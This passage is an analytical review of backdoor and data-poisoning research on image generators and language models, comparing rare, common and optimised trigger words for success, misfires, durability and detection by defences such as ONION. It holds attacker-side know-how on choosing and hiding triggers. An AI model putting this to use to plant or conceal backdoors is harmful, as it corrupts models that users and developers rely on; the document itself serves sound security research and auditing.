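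None of these models generates images from text. The DNA models predict what comes next, which may make the last token unusually important, whereas an image generator's cross-attention can draw on the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt. If the generator's encoder gives "varnook" a clearly different vector from "nook", the rarity of the whole string may be what matters. If the two vectors are similar, the attacker is competing with every caption about a nook.

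### Invented words that already produce pictures

A string that appears in no caption can still affect the image a model generates. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Daras and Dimakis reported that some strings of apparent gibberish led OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to draw recognisable things, such as birds, fairly consistently. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Millière built new words by joining fragments of words for the same thing in several languages, and image generators often drew that thing. The models had already learned the fragments' meanings from other text.

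The competing-examples formula gives a poisoned share of 100 percent for a word with no clean examples, as if the model had no associations with it. In practice the model already associates the word with something, and the poisoned pairs have to displace that association. An unpoisoned model prompted with "a varnook" might well draw a cosy corner with a chair in it, because the word contains "nook".

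## How published studies choose and screen rare trigger words

Even invented words can carry meaning, so an attacker who wants a meaningless trigger has to check more than how rare a word is. Published studies vary a lot in how much of this checking they describe. In Hydra, an attack that plants many backdoors in one shared model, Wang and colleagues take their trigger words from web captions but don't report how rare those words are.

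### Hydra's word list and search

Wang and colleagues take low-frequency words from what they call "LAION prompts", presumably the captions, then remove offensive terms as well as symbols that do not depict anything. They do not state how many captions they counted, what frequency they treated as low, or how many words remained.

The list could be almost any size. If they kept only dictionary words below the cutoff in the Nightshade study (0.04 percent of captions), it would have about 21,000 entries. If they kept every odd string in the English part of LAION, it could have hundreds of millions. Removing symbols may have eliminated some product codes, but the paper does not define a symbol. (The team is much more open about a different list. For the everyday objects that the attack swaps, the paper prints the full instructions that the researchers gave a language model for filtering.)

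A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution, then searches the list for good triggers. It scores a random sample of words, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by recombining them or changing a few letters. If a candidate is not on the list, the software replaces it with the listed word closest in spelling.

The scores come from the text encoder alone, without generating any images. Suppose the attacker wants "varnook" to turn bicycles into teapots. The software inserts the word into prompts about bicycles and compares the vectors, using four terms:

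- Target alignment raises the score if "a varnook bicycle on a beach" lies close to "a teapot on a beach".
- Clean deviation lowers the score if the prompt with "varnook" lies far from the same prompt without it.
- Trigger concentration lowers the score if prompts with the word bunch together, so that varnook bicycles on beaches, in kitchens and in snow all get nearly the same vector.
- Cross-concept interference lowers the score if the word also shifts prompts about other things, such as "a dog on a sofa".

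The first two terms conflict, because a prompt that moves towards teapots almost always moves away from bicycles. None of the four terms uses the word's frequency, so once a word is on the list, its score doesn't depend on whether it appears in two captions or 2,000.

The alignment term also favours words that already have a kind of meaning to the encoder. The first attacker uses an unmodified encoder, so a word scores well on this term if it already moves bicycle prompts towards teapots. This fits poorly with the paper's description of its candidates as words with "low prior activation frequency".

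### What "low prior activation frequency" could mean

The phrase comes from the appendix, where Wang and colleagues say that their filtering preserves such words. In the main text, they claim instead that rare words seldom occur in the training data and are therefore less likely to bring strong meanings with them. They infer the strength of a word's meaning from its frequency, but report no measurement of either.

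The phrase could mean corpus frequency, which researchers can measure by counting captions. It could also mean prior activation, which they can measure only by generating images from an unpoisoned model with and without the word. Or it could mean false activation, but Hydra's filter can't have measured that because it runs before the backdoor exists.

These quantities can differ widely for the same word. The invented word "teapotto" presumably appears in few captions or none, but an unpoisoned generator would probably draw a teapot from it. "With" appears in a vast number of captions, but adding it to a prompt usually changes little. "Varnook" may be absent from the captions and have only a weak effect on an unpoisoned model, yet cause many false activations if the poisoned model learns to respond to "nook".

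(An innocent user might also type the whole trigger by chance, which doesn't count as a false activation. That risk depends on how often the word appears in prompts, not in captions.)

High prior activation can make an attack look more successful than it is. Someone who claimed to have planted teapots under the trigger "teapotto" could report an attack success rate near 100 percent without poisoning anything. A simple check is to run the triggered prompts through the untouched model. Wang and colleagues report the untouched model's clean accuracy and image quality in their main results but leave its attack success rate blank. That figure would have measured prior activation directly. Prior activation probably explains little of Hydra's success, since one of its triggers turns sunglasses into a sandwich, and few words would do that without poisoning. The paper also shows sample images in which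 a wrong trigger leaves the picture unchanged, but it gives no rate of false activations.

### Rare words for harmless purposes

Research unrelated to attacks already distinguished rare words from meaningless ones in 2022. DreamBooth is a method for teaching an image generator about a particular subject, such as the user's own dog, from three to five photographs. Each photograph gets a caption with an unusual identifier followed by the word "dog". In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted an identifier with a weak prior, meaning little existing association, in both the language model and the image model.

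Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary English words worked poorly because the generator first had to unlearn their meaning. They call random strings of letters and digits hazardous because the tokenizer may split them into single characters, which already have strong associations in the image model. Such strings often worked no better than common words. Instead, they looked up rare tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary and turned short sequences of them back into text.

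This lookup still uses rarity as a stand-in for a weak prior. For one model, the team sampled tokens from a range of positions in the vocabulary, but a token's position is not a count of the captions that contain it. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) says it is unclear how DreamBooth defines rarity or how well the chosen identifiers perform. The earliest public implementation used "sks", which is rare in ordinary English but is also the name of a Soviet rifle, so a generator may well associate it with guns. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) nevertheless describes the selected tokens as having weak semantic associations, although looking up a token's position does not test for that.

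*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), which describes another harmless way to add new subjects, comes closest to the caption cutoff that Hydra lacks. The team counted how often each of 49,408 tokens occurred in 200,000 LAION captions and chose one with about five to ten occurrences. If each occurrence was in a different caption, that is 0.0025 to 0.005 percent of captions. It sounds tiny, but "alien" appears in 0.0087 percent of LAION-Aesthetic captions, so this "rare" token is roughly a third to a half as common as "alien". At the same rate, the English part of LAION-5B would contain it in some 58,000 to 116,000 captions. (A token can also be part of a longer word, so these figures don't translate directly into word counts.)

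Researchers can also measure prior activation directly. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) describes a test of whether the sound of a nonsense word affects the image a generator produces. People tend to associate some sounds with sharp shapes and others with round ones. The researchers built nonsense words from letters of each type, had image generators draw them, and used CLIP to score how sharp the images looked on average. Researchers could test a candidate trigger such as "varnook" in a similar way, by generating many images with the word and many without it, then scoring both sets for teapots.

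### Studies that give numbers

Studies of language models and code models report more about frequency, though they count different things. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots with a backdoor that responds to a word in their own earlier answers. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how a backdoor passes from a "teacher" language model to a "student" trained to imitate it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* used whole phrases as triggers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) studied code models in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, using unusual but valid programming styles as triggers.

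| Study | What the researchers counted | Where | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversation rounds containing a word | Three chat datasets | None stated |
| Fu and colleagues | Occurrences of a word | Corpora "such as Wikipedia and C4" | 2 to 50 occurrences |
| *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* | Frequency of a phrase | Five text collections | None stated |
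| Ye and colleagues | Code examples containing a pattern | The Stack, a collection of public code | Below 10% of examples |

The range of 2 to 50 occurrences means little because Fu and colleagues do not state how much text they counted. Fifty occurrences is a rate of five per million in ten million words, but one per two billion in 100 billion words. They probably counted a small sample, because one of their example triggers is "orchid", which must occur far more than 50 times in all of Wikipedia.

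They also exclude short words, numbers, proper nouns and words written entirely in capitals. These rules would remove many of the brand names and part numbers in LAION captions, and the minimum of two occurrences would remove every string that appears only once. A study that uses these rules therefore chooses from far fewer rare words than web captions contain.

Zhang and colleagues chose "dormant" as a trigger. The word appears in 0.057 percent of conversation rounds in UltraChat, 0.020 percent in ChatAlpaca and 0.193 percent in WildChat. WildChat contains conversations with real users, while the other two datasets are machine-generated, so an attacker who had checked only the synthetic data would have underestimated how often the word comes up in real conversations.

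The team also decided against rarer words. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appears in only 0.004 percent of WildChat rounds and in no ChatAlpaca rounds. But the chatbot itself has to produce the trigger in answer to an innocent question, and it is hard to elicit "petrichor" without suspicious phrasing. "Penguin", which was also less frequent than "dormant" in WildChat, would have restricted the conversation to a narrow topic.

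Other work also gives reasons to avoid the rarest words. *BFClass* (2021), which tested triggers for text classifiers, recommends words of medium frequency. It rules out the most common words because the share of the data that an attacker had to poison rose almost linearly with the share of documents containing the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) looked for backdoors that survive distillation, in which a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first. Tokens that appeared more often in the distillation data generally transferred the backdoor better, which makes sense because the second model has little chance to learn a response to a token it rarely or never sees. The best frequency for an attacker therefore depends partly on how the trigger has to reach the model.

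Ye and colleagues define pattern prevalence as the share of clean code examples that naturally contain a pattern, and they treat anything below 10 percent as low. That is 250 times the Nightshade cutoff for words in captions, so a pattern that counts as low-prevalence in one study can be very common by the standard of another. In an experiment with two naming conventions, Ye and colleagues found that the attack became less successful as the pattern became more common in the clean data. At a prevalence of 60 percent, the average success rate was below 50 percent.

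Among patterns that are already uncommon, however, rarer triggers did not always work better. Ye and colleagues tested two triggers in a model that looks for defects in C code, with 1 percent of the training data poisoned. One way of writing an increment, which appears in 0.44 percent of the C code in The Stack, worked 25 percent of the time. A naming convention that appears in 1.48 percent worked 97 percent of the time.

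Their second criterion, trigger sensitivity, measures how quickly the model's training error on poisoned examples falls in the first few passes through the data. It correlated with attack success at 0.84 on one task and 0.79 on another. Unlike frequency, this criterion requires an attacker to run trial poisonings first.

### Rare triggers that misfire

Screening trigger phrases for rarity does not ensure a low rate of false activation. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the researchers did not have their models' pretraining data, so they checked candidate phrases against five substitutes: two large web collections, Wikipedia, the medical archive PubMed and the programming site Stack Overflow. Models trained with short medical phrases as triggers showed the planted behaviour on 28 to 29 percent of inputs without them, almost as often as a model whose backdoor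 had no trigger (32 percent). For the phrases that best separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, the rate was between 0 and 18 percent. The medical phrases' rarity is a little surprising, since PubMed is one of the five collections, and the paper gives no phrase counts that would explain it.

The measured rate also depends heavily on which prompts the researchers test. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma, one of Google's open models, harmful questions after two kinds of conversation. With 5 percent poisoning, the model failed to refuse 1 percent of the time after an ordinary conversation, and about 17 percent of the time after a conversation that was designed to elicit the trigger word but did not contain it.

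Fu and colleagues made their clean prompts similar to the triggered ones, for example by replacing "orchid" with "flower". In their main comparison, the student model gave harmful answers to 89 percent of triggered prompts and 16 percent of clean ones, with large variation between runs. Some of the harmful answers to clean prompts may be ordinary failures to refuse, unrelated to the backdoor.

Image generators seem to have a similar problem. *TokenScanner* (2026) examined LoRAs, small add-on files that modify a generator, and found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens close to it in the text encoder's vector space, could also set off the backdoor. A test for false activations of "varnook" should therefore include prompts with "nook" and with words of similar spelling or meaning.

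### How many images an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor knows that "varnook" is the trigger and runs 300 prompts without it through the poisoned model. None of the images shows an unexpected teapot. If the true rate of false activation is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

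$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 images, $p$ is 0.99 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 images, again with no activations. One unexpected teapot among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. The same calculation works for prior activation if the auditor runs prompts with "varnook" through an unpoisoned model and counts teapots.

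A bound of 1 percent is not very reassuring for a popular service, because one that generates a million images a day could still produce up to 10,000 unexpected teapots daily. Many published tests are too small to establish even that bound. Wang and colleagues had people judge 100 images per model, and a perfect score on 100 images only bounds the error rate at about 3 percent.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers sent 5,000 general-purpose requests to each of several backdoored language-model agents. One-word triggers produced false positives on 0.8 to 1.2 percent of requests, two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3 percent, and five-word triggers on 0.1 percent. Some of those requests may have contained the trigger words by chance. A smaller test with 300 prompts would probably detect false positives at the one-word rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would produce no false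 positives about 74 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge never misses an activation. Generating thirty images from each of ten prompts yields 300 images but little evidence about other prompts. If an automatic judge overlooks a fifth of the teapots, the bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent. The bound applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor tested, so prompts with "nook" need a separate sample. If only three of the 300 images came from such prompts, the test might miss a backdoor that activates on a large share of them.

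Screening a whole vocabulary this way would take a lot of compute. Testing 1,000 candidate words with 300 images each requires 300,000 images. Even then, if every word had a true activation rate of 1 percent, about 49 would show no activations by chance. Scoring words in the text encoder, as Hydra does, takes far less compute. But closeness between vectors is only indirect evidence of what the model will generate, so it makes sense to generate images for at least the few words that score best.

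An auditor who does not know the trigger can learn much less from the same test. After seeing 300 ordinary pictures, the auditor can conclude only that prompts of that kind rarely activate the backdoor, if there is one.

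## Controlled experiments with rare, common and optimised triggers

A clean test of rarity would plant the same backdoor in two copies of a model, with "varnook" as the trigger in one and a common word such as "beautiful" in the other. With identical poisoned pictures and training, any difference in how often blue teapots appeared would come from the word. Published experiments on image generators usually change something else as well, such as the training method or the language of the prompt. The Hydra study, which has the most striking results on trigger choice, may not have varied rarity.

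### Searched and random triggers in Hydra

Wang and colleagues had eight simulated attackers fine-tune the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one after another. Together they planted between 50 and 500 object swaps, such as replacing sunglasses with a sandwich. With 50 swaps, human raters judged that 98.8 percent of triggered LAION prompts produced the intended object and that 98.3 percent of ordinary prompts still produced correct images. With 500 swaps, the figures were 97.5 and 96.6 percent. On two newer versions of the model, the attack succeeded 96.6 percent of the time for SDXL and 94.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

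The team reran five older attacks for comparison. With 500 swaps, the most successful was Nightshade, at 86.7 percent, and that model drew only 59.1 percent of ordinary prompts correctly. This is poor evidence about trigger words, because the attacks also differ in how they train the model. (Nightshade in its original form doesn't even have a trigger.) A smaller test on the 50-swap model is more useful. Wang and colleagues replaced the searched triggers with random ones, Hydra's training with ordinary fine-tuning, or both:

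| Trigger | Training | Success, human | Success, CLIP | Clean accuracy, human | Clean accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 76.1% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 41.7% |
| Searched | Ordinary | 85.0% | 91.7% | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| Random | Hydra | 92.5% | 81.7% | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| Searched | Hydra | 98.8% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 93.9% |

Under Hydra's training, the searched trigger beat the random one by 6.3 points on success and by 53 points on clean accuracy, as judged by people. The second gap is surprising because the prompts used to measure clean accuracy contain no trigger. The random trigger must have harmed the model during training. Hydra's training alters the text encoder, which processes every prompt. If a trigger's vector starts far from its target, the encoder may have to change more and shift the vectors of other words. Wang and colleagues also attribute the damage to interference,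 but they do not report how much the encoder changed in each case.

This comparison tests the search and gives little evidence about rarity. The team does not state where the random trigger came from, but elsewhere they present the search as an alternative to "random rare tokens", so both triggers were probably rare. If so, rarity alone was not enough to make a good trigger, since the model drew more than half of ordinary prompts wrongly when the trigger was a rare word chosen at random.

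Moving the trigger from just before the object's name to the end of the prompt also reduced success, from 98.8 to 88.7 percent. That drop is larger than the one from using a random word, and it makes success rates hard to compare between studies that place the trigger differently.

The decimals in the human scores mean little, because each score is based on only 100 images, each rated by one person. If each score came from a single set of 100 images, the 95 percent interval for the 6.3-point gain in success would be roughly 1 to 12 points. The team reports averaging over several runs, which would narrow that interval. The gap in clean accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

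Some of the numbers also look like copying errors. EvilEdit, one of the older attacks, has identical scores on LAION, COCO and ImageNet prompts, although even the untouched model scored differently on the three. The first row of the table above should come from LAION prompts, but all four of its figures match Nightshade's scores on COCO, so it would be unwise to calculate anything from that row. On ImageNet, Hydra's clean accuracy rose from 62.5 to 91.6 percent as the number of planted swaps increased from 50 to 500, the opposite of what one would expect.

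### A look-alike letter against everyday words

Unified models use a single network to generate text and pictures, both as sequences of tokens. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several of these models and compared an unusual trigger with common words such as "cool". For the unusual trigger, they replaced every "o" in the prompt with the Greek letter omicron, which looks the same but is a different character to a computer.

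The researchers attacked two models, Liquid and Janus-Pro, in two ways. For data poisoning, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 image-text pairs, 100 of them poisoned. For direct training, they also controlled the training objective, as an attacker on the shared-model route could. An automatic classifier then checked 1,000 triggered pictures for each combination of model, method, trigger and target. The targets included a rainbow flag, a pear logo and smoking.

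The look-alike letter worked 57.83 percent of the time on average, and the common words 52.52 percent. The lead is less consistent than it sounds. The averages cover twelve matched pairs of results, and each kind of trigger won six of them. Three pairs account for nearly 90 percent of the gap. Human raters saw a smaller difference, with averages of 53.5 and 50.4 percent for pictures that clearly showed the target. On a third model, Emu3, which the main averages leave out, the common words did better:

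| Model and method | Look-alike letter | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid, data poisoning | 56.2% | 51.5% |
| Janus-Pro, data poisoning | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Liquid, direct training | 68.6% | 54.9% |
| Janus-Pro, direct training | 41.7% | 36.7% |
| Emu3, direct training | 22.3% | 30.7% |

(Each figure is an average over three targets, as scored by the classifier.)

For data poisoning, which is closer to what an outsider could do through the web, the overall averages were nearly equal, at 60.5 percent for the letter and 59.3 percent for the words.

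Braun and colleagues expected the strange character to give a stronger signal because it does not appear in ordinary text. But they did not test any rare words, and a look-alike letter differs from a rare word in other ways. For example, a prompt with five o's contains the look-alike five times, whereas a trigger word appears once. This repetition could explain some of the letter's lead in the direct-training tests.

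The common words may also have been rare in the small fine-tuning set, leaving few clean captions to compete with the poisoned ones. Braun and colleagues do not report how often their trigger words occurred in the 9,900 clean captions. A word as frequent as "dragon" is in LAION-Aesthetic would appear in about five of them. With 100 poisoned captions, the competing-examples formula then gives a poisoned share of about 95 percent, close to the 100 percent for an invented word. The result could be quite different for a model trained from scratch on billions of captions, which the team did not try.

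A trigger's existing meaning made little difference. The team poisoned Liquid so that five ordinary words, some related to smoking and some not, would trigger smoking content. This version of the attack succeeded only if the picture showed smoking and the accompanying text contained a planted keyword. "Tobacco" succeeded 66.8 percent of the time and "pillow" 66.2 percent, and all five words fell between 62.6 and 66.8 percent.

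Hydra's search would presumably have scored "tobacco" well above "pillow", because it looks for words that already push a prompt towards the target. The two findings can both be right, because each copy of Liquid in this test carried one backdoor, while Hydra's models carried at least 50. When a model carries that many, a trigger that needs only a small change to the encoder may help mainly by leaving the other backdoors and ordinary prompts undisturbed.

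### Triggers that also have honest pictures

If honest examples of a trigger compete with poisoned ones, adding honest examples should make an attack fail. A small 2024 experiment comes close to testing this directly. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues used two personalisation tools, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, but trained them on pictures that didn't match the text. Textual Inversion adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and learns a vector for it. DreamBooth builds its identifier from existing tokens and retrains the denoiser.

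In one test, the team used six training pictures and a trigger phrase made of an unusual identifier and the word "car". When all six pictures showed a particular dog, the phrase reliably produced dogs with Textual Inversion and usually did with DreamBooth. The researchers then replaced some of the dogs with ordinary cars, which are honest examples of the phrase, and repeated the test with "fridge" in place of "car":

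| Dogs among the six pictures | New token, car | New token, fridge | Existing tokens, car | Existing tokens, fridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

With one or two dog pictures, the attack failed in every column. Clean pictures therefore protected the phrase, as expected from the competing-examples argument. But success was not proportional to the poisoned share. The attack almost never worked when a third of the pictures were poisoned, and worked between 0 and 75 percent of the time when half were. Success also depended heavily on the object. With existing tokens and four dog pictures, the attack worked 3 percent of the time for "car" and every time for "fridge". Each percentage comes from 100 images made with one prompt,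 so the exact thresholds may not mean much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that attackers should prefer new tokens. Across five kinds of target object, attacks through new tokens succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, while the success rate for existing tokens ranged from 44 to 100 percent. On ordinary prompts, models attacked through new tokens still drew all seven test objects correctly about 99 percent of the time, but models attacked through existing tokens averaged 54 percent for cans and dogs and 6 percent for fridges.

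The two tools train different parts of the model, so this result does not establish that the rarest possible trigger, a token nobody has ever used, is best. Textual Inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged, so a prompt without the new token runs through what is effectively the original model. DreamBooth trains the denoiser on a handful of mismatched pictures, which would probably damage the results of ordinary prompts whatever the trigger was. A fair comparison would have used the same training method for a new token and existing tokens.

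The picture-replacement test may help to explain why studies disagree about how a trigger's rarity affects an attack's success. Success seems to depend on how many clean examples the attack has to overcome, and general rarity is only a rough guide to that number. In the unified-model experiments, probably few clean examples competed with the attack even for everyday words, so using an unusual character could help little. The code-model results of Ye and colleagues fit this explanation too. Their attack weakened as its trigger pattern became common in the clean data, yet among uncommon patterns the rarer one did much worse. Once clean examples are scarce, other properties of the trigger seem to determine how well the attack works.

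### Words in other languages

Indonesian and Japanese words are presumably much rarer than English words in Stable Diffusion's training data. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2026 conference poster, Kakebayashi and Mori tested whether poisoning affects non-English prompts more. They fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and up to 1,000 mislabelled ones, such as pictures of cats with English captions about dogs. The attack had no trigger. They prompted the models for dogs in ten languages and counted how many images showed cats, then did the same for three other pairs of objects.

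Although all the poisoned captions were in English, English prompts were the most resistant to the poisoning on Stable Diffusion 2. With 250 poisoned pairs, more than half of the Indonesian and Japanese prompts produced images of the wrong object. The pattern was less uniform on SDXL, where Spanish and Portuguese were closer to English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts remained highly vulnerable.

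The amount of training data in a language did not significantly predict the attack's success (r = −0.388, p = 0.303), but the language's distance from English, based on features such as word order and ancestry, did (r = 0.858, p = 0.003). Attacks still tended to be more successful in languages with less training data, as they would if rarity helped. The p-values are consistent with a sample of nine languages. At that size, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of rarity.

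A follow-up experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the model and measured the result. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on a million Indonesian pairs before attacking it with 100 poisoned pairs. When this extra training changed only the text encoder, the attack's success rate in Indonesian fell from 29.8 to 0.8 percent, the same as the rate in English. When it changed only the denoiser, the rate fell to 15.6 percent. More examples therefore made the attack less successful even without a better encoder, though correcting the encoder's vectors had a much larger effect.

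Kakebayashi and Mori suggest that the encoder places prompts in distant languages away from English prompts with the same meaning, so the model learns those concepts less securely. Something similar might hold for odd strings in English captions. If two words are equally rare, the one that the encoder places badly might be easier to corrupt. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test individual rare words.

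### Triggers that fire by accident

Rare triggers have a clearer advantage in keeping a backdoor from activating unintentionally, though the early evidence for this in image generators is limited. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues noted that related work usually relied on rare tokens and asked whether common words could serve instead. Their first attempt, with "I love diffusion", produced a backdoor that also responded to parts of the phrase. They then trained the model to respond as an unmodified model would to ordinary captions with part of the phrase at the front or the whole phrase elsewhere. After this change, the planted patch appeared only when the prompt began with the full phrase.

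The researchers show both outcomes in sample images but give no rates. They also did not try a phrase made of rare words with the original training, so some of the misfires may have happened because the trigger had several parts, whether or not those parts were common. Their usual trigger, a single invisible character, has no parts that could misfire.

Huang and colleagues did not run into this problem when they used "beautiful car" as a trigger. Although both words are common, they added the whole phrase to the vocabulary as a new token with its own vector. In their samples, "beautiful" and "car" still produced normal images when used separately. This method requires changing the model's vocabulary, so an attacker cannot carry it out by poisoning web data alone.

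The sharpest contrast between common and rare triggers comes from a language-model experiment in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026). When the trigger was a very common word, the backdoor fired on 61.3 percent of prompts that did not contain it, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 percent for two short rare strings. The common word also had the highest success rate when present, 65.9 percent against about 53 percent for the rare strings. Including the common word therefore raised the rate by less than five percentage points, while including either rare string raised it by about 50. The team edited the model's weights directly. Data poisoning might produce a smaller contrast, because clean examples of a common word could teach the model to ignore it.

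Combining words is another way to avoid misfires. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, adding a second trigger word for language-model agents cut false activations by roughly three quarters, and success rose by about a point. The comparison didn't control for the rarity of the words. Still, a pair of fairly common words is much rarer than either word alone, so a combination can partly substitute for a rare word.

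That may also be why trigger length mattered more than rarity in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. A longer trigger gives the model more to check, but this only helps if the model learns to require all of it, which it failed to do with the first version of "I love diffusion".

In the unified models, common-word triggers did not misfire more often than the look-alike letter. When the prompt contained no trigger, the planted target appeared in about 1.0 percent of pictures from the models with common-word triggers and 1.1 percent from those with the look-alike letter. This test used the same 1,000 prompts as the success test, with the trigger removed. They probably included few near misses, such as "coolest" for "cool", so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The training data may also have limited misfires, because 99 percent of the pairs in the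 data-poisoning tests were clean and showed the model what to do when the trigger was absent.

The amount of poison had a larger effect on misfires than the type of trigger. Braun and colleagues kept the same everyday word and the same amount of training, but raised the poisoned share of the data. This was the version of the attack that plants a picture and a text together:

| Poisoned share | Attack success | Target without the trigger |
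|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 72.3% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 86.4% | 5.7% |

An attacker who needs a lot of poison to overcome a word's ordinary meaning could therefore cause more misfires. A rare trigger might avoid some of them by needing less poison, although none of these experiments separates the effect of rarity from the effect of the amount of poison.

None of the rates includes people who type the whole trigger by chance. There could be many of them if the trigger is a common word, and better training can't stop them from setting off the attack, because the trigger is in their prompt. Whether this is a drawback depends on the attacker. Braun and colleagues imagine a user who happens to write "cool" and gets a picture that promotes something harmful. A word that nobody types would be useless for that attack. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally,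 and wants nobody else to discover it, would prefer a word that nobody else types.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

People often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures, which may gradually remove a backdoor. A rare trigger should last longer, because the new captions are unlikely to pair it with ordinary pictures.

Zhai and colleagues tested part of this argument. They planted a landscape patch in Stable Diffusion and then continued training on ordinary LAION pairs. The patch survived, and the model's output differed only slightly from the planted image. In other runs, they inserted the trigger into 20 or 50 percent of the new captions without changing the images. The backdoor weakened gradually when the trigger appeared at random positions in the captions, but soon disappeared when it appeared at the beginning, where the attack had placed it.

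Innocent uses of a trigger can thus erase a backdoor, but these experiments included far more of them than ordinary captions would. If the batches were the same size as in the attack, the longest run used about 160,000 captions, of which 20 percent, or 32,000, contained the trigger. At their LAION-Aesthetic frequencies, "night" would appear in about 350 captions in a run of that length and "alien" in about 14. Even a backdoor tied to a fairly common word might therefore survive a short round of fine-tuning, in which case choosing a rarer word would make little practical difference.

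Hydra's triggers also lasted well. Wang and colleagues planted Hydra's backdoors and then modified the same model with five other attack methods, which lowered Hydra's success rate from 98.8 to 89.2 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoors gradually. The team did not repeat either test with common words, so we can't tell how much the rare words contributed to this durability.

Distillation seems to reverse the advantage of rare triggers, since more frequent trigger tokens generally transferred better in the language models of *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. The results probably differ because of what the later data pair with the trigger. In the fine-tuning test by Zhai and colleagues, every new caption with the trigger came with an innocent picture, so more appearances weakened the backdoor. In distillation, the poisoned model produces the training examples, so examples that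 contain the trigger can also contain the planted behaviour.

The same could happen if a developer trained a new image generator on pictures from a poisoned one. If the prompts came from real users, hardly any would contain "varnook", so the new model would have little chance to learn about the teapots. It would be much more likely to learn a backdoor tied to "cool".

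## Tests of defences that look for unusual words

A trigger that nobody else types may also be easy to notice. For this reason, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, use look-alike letters and familiar phrases as triggers instead of rare words. They claim, without testing it, that people and defence software can easily spot a string like "cf", which early attacks on language models used.

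Other teams have tested defences that should catch such strings, mostly on text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. A backdoored classifier gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. In these tests, rare words were harder to detect than Jiang and colleagues suggest, and they would probably be even harder to detect in web captions.

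### Deleting the word that does not fit

The best-known method is ONION, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*. Take a review with a planted trigger, "I really love cf this 3D movie." A language model first computes the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text:

$$p_0 = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $P$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the ones before it. The software then removes one word at a time and computes the perplexity again. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

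$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. Removing "cf" makes the sentence much more probable, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes every word above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on ordinary sentences.

They tried this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on film reviews, tweets and news articles. Attack success fell by 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by about one point. Averaging the published results by type of trigger gives a less expected picture:

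| Trigger | Success without ONION | Success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 98% | 49% |
| Words of medium frequency | 99% | 21% |
| Common words | 87% | 22% |
| A whole sentence | 100% | 62% |

(Each row averages nine results, from three datasets and three classifier set-ups.)

ONION reduced success less for rare words (first row) than for medium-frequency words in all nine comparisons, so rare words were not the easiest case for the defence. One reason may be that perplexity measures how well a word fits its context, and a fairly common word also fits badly if the attacker inserts it at a random point in a sentence.

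The number of trigger words may also matter. The team inserted one per film review, three per tweet and five per news article, and ONION's shortfall on rare words was 18, 31 and 36 points respectively. Perhaps one surviving rare word is enough to set off the backdoor, while a more common word works only alongside the others. Qi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

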